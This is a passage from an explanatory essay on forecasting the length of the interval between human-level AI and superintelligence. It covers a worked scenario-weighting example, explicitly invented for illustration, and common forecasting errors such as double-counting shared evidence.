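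METR's alternative model has eight parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. It still predicts that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research by late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. This suggests progress could be very fast even without the strongest feedback. But METR built this simpler model from the more complex one, so it is only a partial check on the more complex model's results.

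Past forecasts give some reason to trust the faster estimates more. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A panel surveyed this spring may also have underestimated progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, while the survey was still open.

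These results are about how fast AI improves while people still direct the research. They are weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Nobody can score forecasts of how long the interval lasts until it has ended.

### Building an estimate

A reader can make a rough estimate without a 33-parameter model. The first step is to define when the interval starts and ends. In this example, it starts when a single system matches the median person on 90% of a fixed list of cognitive tasks, including projects that last weeks. It ends when a system outperforms large expert organisations on virtually all cognitive tasks.

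The next step is to list cases that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. Four are enough here:

- *Strong feedback:* AI research keeps accelerating, and nobody stops it for long.
- *Steady progress:* AI keeps improving without a sustained acceleration.
- *Plateau:* AI levels off without anyone holding it back.
- *Deliberate hold:* governments or companies hold AI below superintelligence for at least five years.

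Pauses of a few weeks, like those of 2026, do not count as a hold and belong in whichever other case applies.

Each case then needs a probability and a range of years. The evidence only loosely constrains the ranges. The growth equation gives about three to almost ninety years for a thousandfold gain, and the results of Burtsev's simulations range from five months to 72 years. All the probabilities and ranges below are invented.

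Each range covers four doublings. The first, for example, doubles from six months to one year, then to two, four and eight years. Each doubling gets a quarter of that case's probability, on the assumption that a forecaster who is unsure between one year and two is about as unsure between ten and twenty.

| Case | Weight | Range | Over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
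| Strong feedback | 40% | 6 months to 8 years | 75% | 17% | 0% |
| Steady progress | 40% | 2.5 to 40 years | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Plateau | 10% | 10 to 160 years | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Deliberate hold | 10% | 5 to 80 years | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **Combined** | 100% | | **90%** | **57%** | **23%** |

To combine the cases, multiply each weight by the chance in its row and add the results. For five years,

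0.4 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.57

On these assumptions, the interval will probably last more than a year. It is slightly more likely than not to last more than five years, and has a bit less than a 25% chance of lasting more than twenty.

Each row below changes the weight of one case to show how the answer depends on it. The other three cases keep the same proportions to one another.

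| Weights | Over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 57% | 23% |
| Strong feedback raised from 40% to 70% | 83% | 37% | 11% |
| Deliberate hold raised from 10% to 40% | 93% | 71% | 32% |

More confidence in strong feedback halves the chance of an interval longer than twenty years and makes one longer than five years unlikely. The chance of more than one year barely changes, mostly because only the range for strong feedback includes anything shorter. If that range were three months to four years instead, the original weights would give an 80 per cent chance of more than one year.

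The estimates in the table also depend on the starting point. If the interval began only when AI beat the best expert at everything, much of the steady progress would already have happened, and the range for that case should be shorter.

### Mistakes that change the answer

A median can leave out most of what a forecaster believes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander writes that self-improvement could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously has a distribution with two peaks. If they give a 51 per cent chance that the interval lasts about a year and a 49 per cent chance that it lasts about thirty, their median is about one year. Moving two percentage points from the first to the second would barely change their view, but it would raise the median to about thirty years.

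For the same reason, the spread of the Metaculus answers is more informative than their median. In July 2025, when the median was about 30 months, forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of less than about eight months, a 25 per cent chance of more than ten years, and a 12 per cent chance of more than fifty. A government that planned for 30 months would be relying on an estimate that the forecasters thought could easily be wrong by years in either direction.

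Alexander also estimates the length of a "diffusion gap", the time between when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 50 per cent chance that this gap lasts less than ten years. The gap is different from the interval, because firms might take that long to adopt human-level AI even if a laboratory built a superintelligence in the meantime.

These forecasts also share evidence, which is easy to count twice. Alexander and the AI Futures Model both rely partly on METR's time horizons, and Alexander helped write the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Metaculus forecasters can read all of this before they answer. Agreement among these forecasts would therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones.

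In the worked example, suppose that rapid growth in time horizons is twice as likely if feedback will be strong as if it won't. Seeing that growth should raise the weight on strong feedback from 40 to 57 per cent, and lower the chance of an interval longer than five years from 57 to 45 per cent. A reader who counts the growth again because another forecaster cites it would wrongly raise the weight to 73 per cent and lower the chance to 35 per cent. Shortening the range for strong feedback because of the same growth would also count it twice.

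A subtler error is to date the start of the interval from a narrow success. An AI that writes all of a company's software may still be unable to run a project in another field, and the years it takes to learn are then wrongly counted as part of the interval. People already disagree about whether the interval has begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Of those polled, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and 5.9 per cent thought superintelligence did. At least 16 per cent therefore believed that the interval had begun and had not ended.

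Anyone who agrees with them should update the estimate as time passes. In the worked example, once the interval has lasted a year, the chance that it lasts more than five years rises from 57 to 63 per cent, because lengths of less than a year have been ruled out. But if that year is counted from a point when AI had mastered only programming, it rules out nothing, and the estimate should not change.
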